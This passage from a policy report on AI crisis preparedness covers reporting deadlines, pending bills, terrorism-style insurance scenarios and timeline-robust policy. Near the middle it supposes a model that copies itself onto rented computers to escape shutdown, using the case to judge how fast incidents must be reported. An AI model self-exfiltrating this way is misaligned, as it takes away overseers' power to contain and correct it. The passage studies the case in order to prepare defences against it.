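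In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy and a new task force, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Names Intelligence Chief Clayton as AI Czar, to Head Task Force* (2026). The appointment gives companies a clearer contact. It doesn't change the legal powers of the agencies under Clayton, and his ability to order a response depends on those powers.

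Mengesha and colleagues found no department in Britain responsible for working out what an AI crisis would require. The Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (2026) addressed Andy Burnham's government in December.

China has instead added AI to an emergency system built for other disasters. Its national response plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026) that the country's emergency law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. Guidelines issued in September 2025 apply these phases to generative AI. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic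 monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

This gives Chinese officials a division of labor they have used in floods and epidemics. But most of the country's AI rules concern harmful content and ordinary security, and Zhang and colleagues find the measures against catastrophe underdeveloped. They want regulators to require if-then commitments from developers, which would fit the first two phases. They compare their proposal to fire-resistant building codes and say they are less interested in fire escapes. Response and recovery would get less attention, the same imbalance Mengesha criticized in Western companies' policies.

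Incident-reporting duties are among the few legal preparations that don't require officials to predict what will happen.

| Rules | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
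| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

In the earlier example of a model that copies itself onto rented computers, a shutdown order could still stop it on day 2 but not by day 10. A report filed 24 hours after the lab notices would arrive on day 2, in time for the order, while one filed after 15 days would be too late to help contain the model. Yet California's 24-hour deadline applies only if somebody is in imminent danger, and an escaped model may not have threatened anyone yet. The deadlines would suit such cases better if loss of control itself required an immediate report.

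The EU code also uses forecasts. Developers who sign it define risk levels, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models will pass the highest level they have reached so far. A regulator can use the estimate to schedule its preparations and still learn of an incident within days if the estimate is wrong.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, compares three larger proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for testing and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

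Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. If AI time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold over those 18 months, and AI would be completing six-month projects by about the end of that period. A new regulator needs time to hire staff and write rules, but Congress could shorten the gap by giving an existing agency temporary power to inspect and stop a model from the day the law passes.

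### Putting a price on disasters that have not happened

Officials deciding how much to spend on preparation need some idea of what a disaster would cost. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes borrowing a method from terrorism insurance. After the September 11 attacks, Congress created a program in which the government and insurers share the largest losses from terrorism. Each year, the Treasury writes a detailed attack scenario and asks insurers what it would cost them.

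In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury specifies the crash coordinates and the length of the cloud outage. Insurers estimate property damage, lost business and injury claims, then work out how much they and the government would each pay. All but the smallest firms must take part, and more than 90% respond. In an earlier exercise about attacks on nuclear power plants, estimated losses exceeded $240 billion.

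Carpenter and colleagues want the government to do the same for AI catastrophes. The terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Much of its work would also apply to AI, because a week without cloud computing costs about as much whether a terrorist or an AI system caused it. A single cost estimate can therefore inform preparation for many events.

Suppose a safety measure costs $50 million a year and would reduce the losses from a $240 billion disaster by a tenth, or $24 billion. The measure pays for itself if the yearly chance of the disaster is above about 0.2%. Officials would still have to judge whether the chance is that high.

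Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to restrain exaggerated fears, since it gives less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. This is doubtful because the insurers take the scenario as given and estimate its cost, so they could put a precise price on an absurd scenario. Someone else would have to decide which scenarios deserved attention.

Insurers also have less at stake in AI than in terrorism, where they take estimates seriously partly because they would have to pay the claims. Anthropic warned in its filing to go public that its insurance might not cover a catastrophic incident and that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover one, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is more hopeful. It describes AI policies with limits in the billions as achievable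 by 2030 if the industry coordinates, but treats cover for catastrophes such as loss of control as a separate problem.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that AI disasters might be global and set off further disasters. But they argue that even rough estimates are useful, because writing the scenarios makes people think of countermeasures, and that terrorism also looked uninsurable in 2001. These arguments are convincing for a long power cut, but not for a permanent loss of human control, after which there might be nobody to file a claim. The existing federal terrorism insurance program also depends on Congress, which had not renewed it as of September 2026, according to *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* (Hemenway, 2026).

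### Policies for any timeline

Sarma and colleagues offer a way to choose between preparations without settling on a date for transformative AI. They begin with the common argument that under-preparing is worse than over-preparing. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unready, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, the people and testing facilities that governments paid for in the 2020s will still have been useful.

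They counter that money spent on speculative scenarios can't go to present problems. Premature rules can favor large companies that can afford to comply, hamper defensive uses of AI, and discourage research. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread out and because nobody can count research that never took place. Taken to extremes, the argument from asymmetry could justify almost any precaution, because there is always some catastrophe that a little more spending might prevent.

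Sarma and colleagues don't declare a winner. They sort policies by how much they depend on a timeline:

| Kind of policy | Examples | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful on any timeline | Technical experts in government, the ability to evaluate AI, tracking of capabilities, international forums | Make it a priority now |
| Useful if AI arrives soon | Strict near-term safety requirements | State the assumption and reassess it |
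| Useful if AI arrives late | Waiting to see how jobs change | State the assumption and reassess it |

The first row includes safety research and evaluation for labs, and better forecasting and better measures of capability for funders. The strategy is meant to work without forecasts, but Sarma and colleagues still want them, mainly to warn planners when to revisit the policies in the other two rows.

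They also want different policies to depend on different evidence. Security measures should depend on what a model can demonstrably do, even before anyone sells it. Support for research should continue steadily, and help for workers can follow observed effects on jobs if the programs already exist. On security, they advise assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a government unprepared for a dangerous capability would face far more harm than one that built testing facilities too early. This same asymmetry argument is persuasive for testing facilities, which are fairly cheap, but weaker for rules that would slow a whole industry.

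Opportunity cost makes the first row harder to fill. A policy can do some good on every timeline and still be a worse use of money than something else on each of them. Suppose a funder has $1 million and three options, with the following illustrative benefits:

| Option | AI arrives in 2028 | AI arrives in 2035 | AI arrives in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General evaluation capacity | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Urgent work on current models | 6 | 1 | 1 |
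| Doctoral training | 0 | 5 | 7 |

Evaluation capacity is useful in every column but is not the best choice in any of them. If 2035 and 2050 are equally likely, it has the highest expected value only when the probability of arrival in 2028 is between about 33% and 54%. Below that range doctoral training has the highest expected value, and above it urgent work does. The case for the "robust" option therefore also depends on a rough estimate of the timeline. Its worst regret is 3, half that of either alternative, which makes it attractive to a funder with no idea which date to believe.

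Sarma and colleagues partly concede the point, since they expect most of their own research agenda not to matter on the shortest timelines. Language models drafted most of their report, and researchers directed and checked the work. Nobody has tested the sorting framework against real budgets.

The category is most convincing for preparations that need little time or money. Naming a lead agency or keeping an emergency contact list takes a few people a few weeks, and it is hard to think of a timeline on which they could do something much more useful with that time. The case is weaker for the tenth million given to an evaluation institute, because that money could fund many other things. A planner should therefore judge each increase in spending separately, even when the institute belongs in the first row.

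LawAI, a research organization for law and AI, supports a strategy called "radical optionality", to which the same test applies. Governments would avoid overregulation for now while rapidly building the institutions, information channels and legal powers to respond to many scenarios. Its proponents believe that some policies would add a good deal of safety without hindering innovation much. Legal powers are easy to create but can cause harm later, as happened to Anthropic and its customers in June. A government can limit this harm by giving each emergency power a stated trigger, an expiry date and court review.
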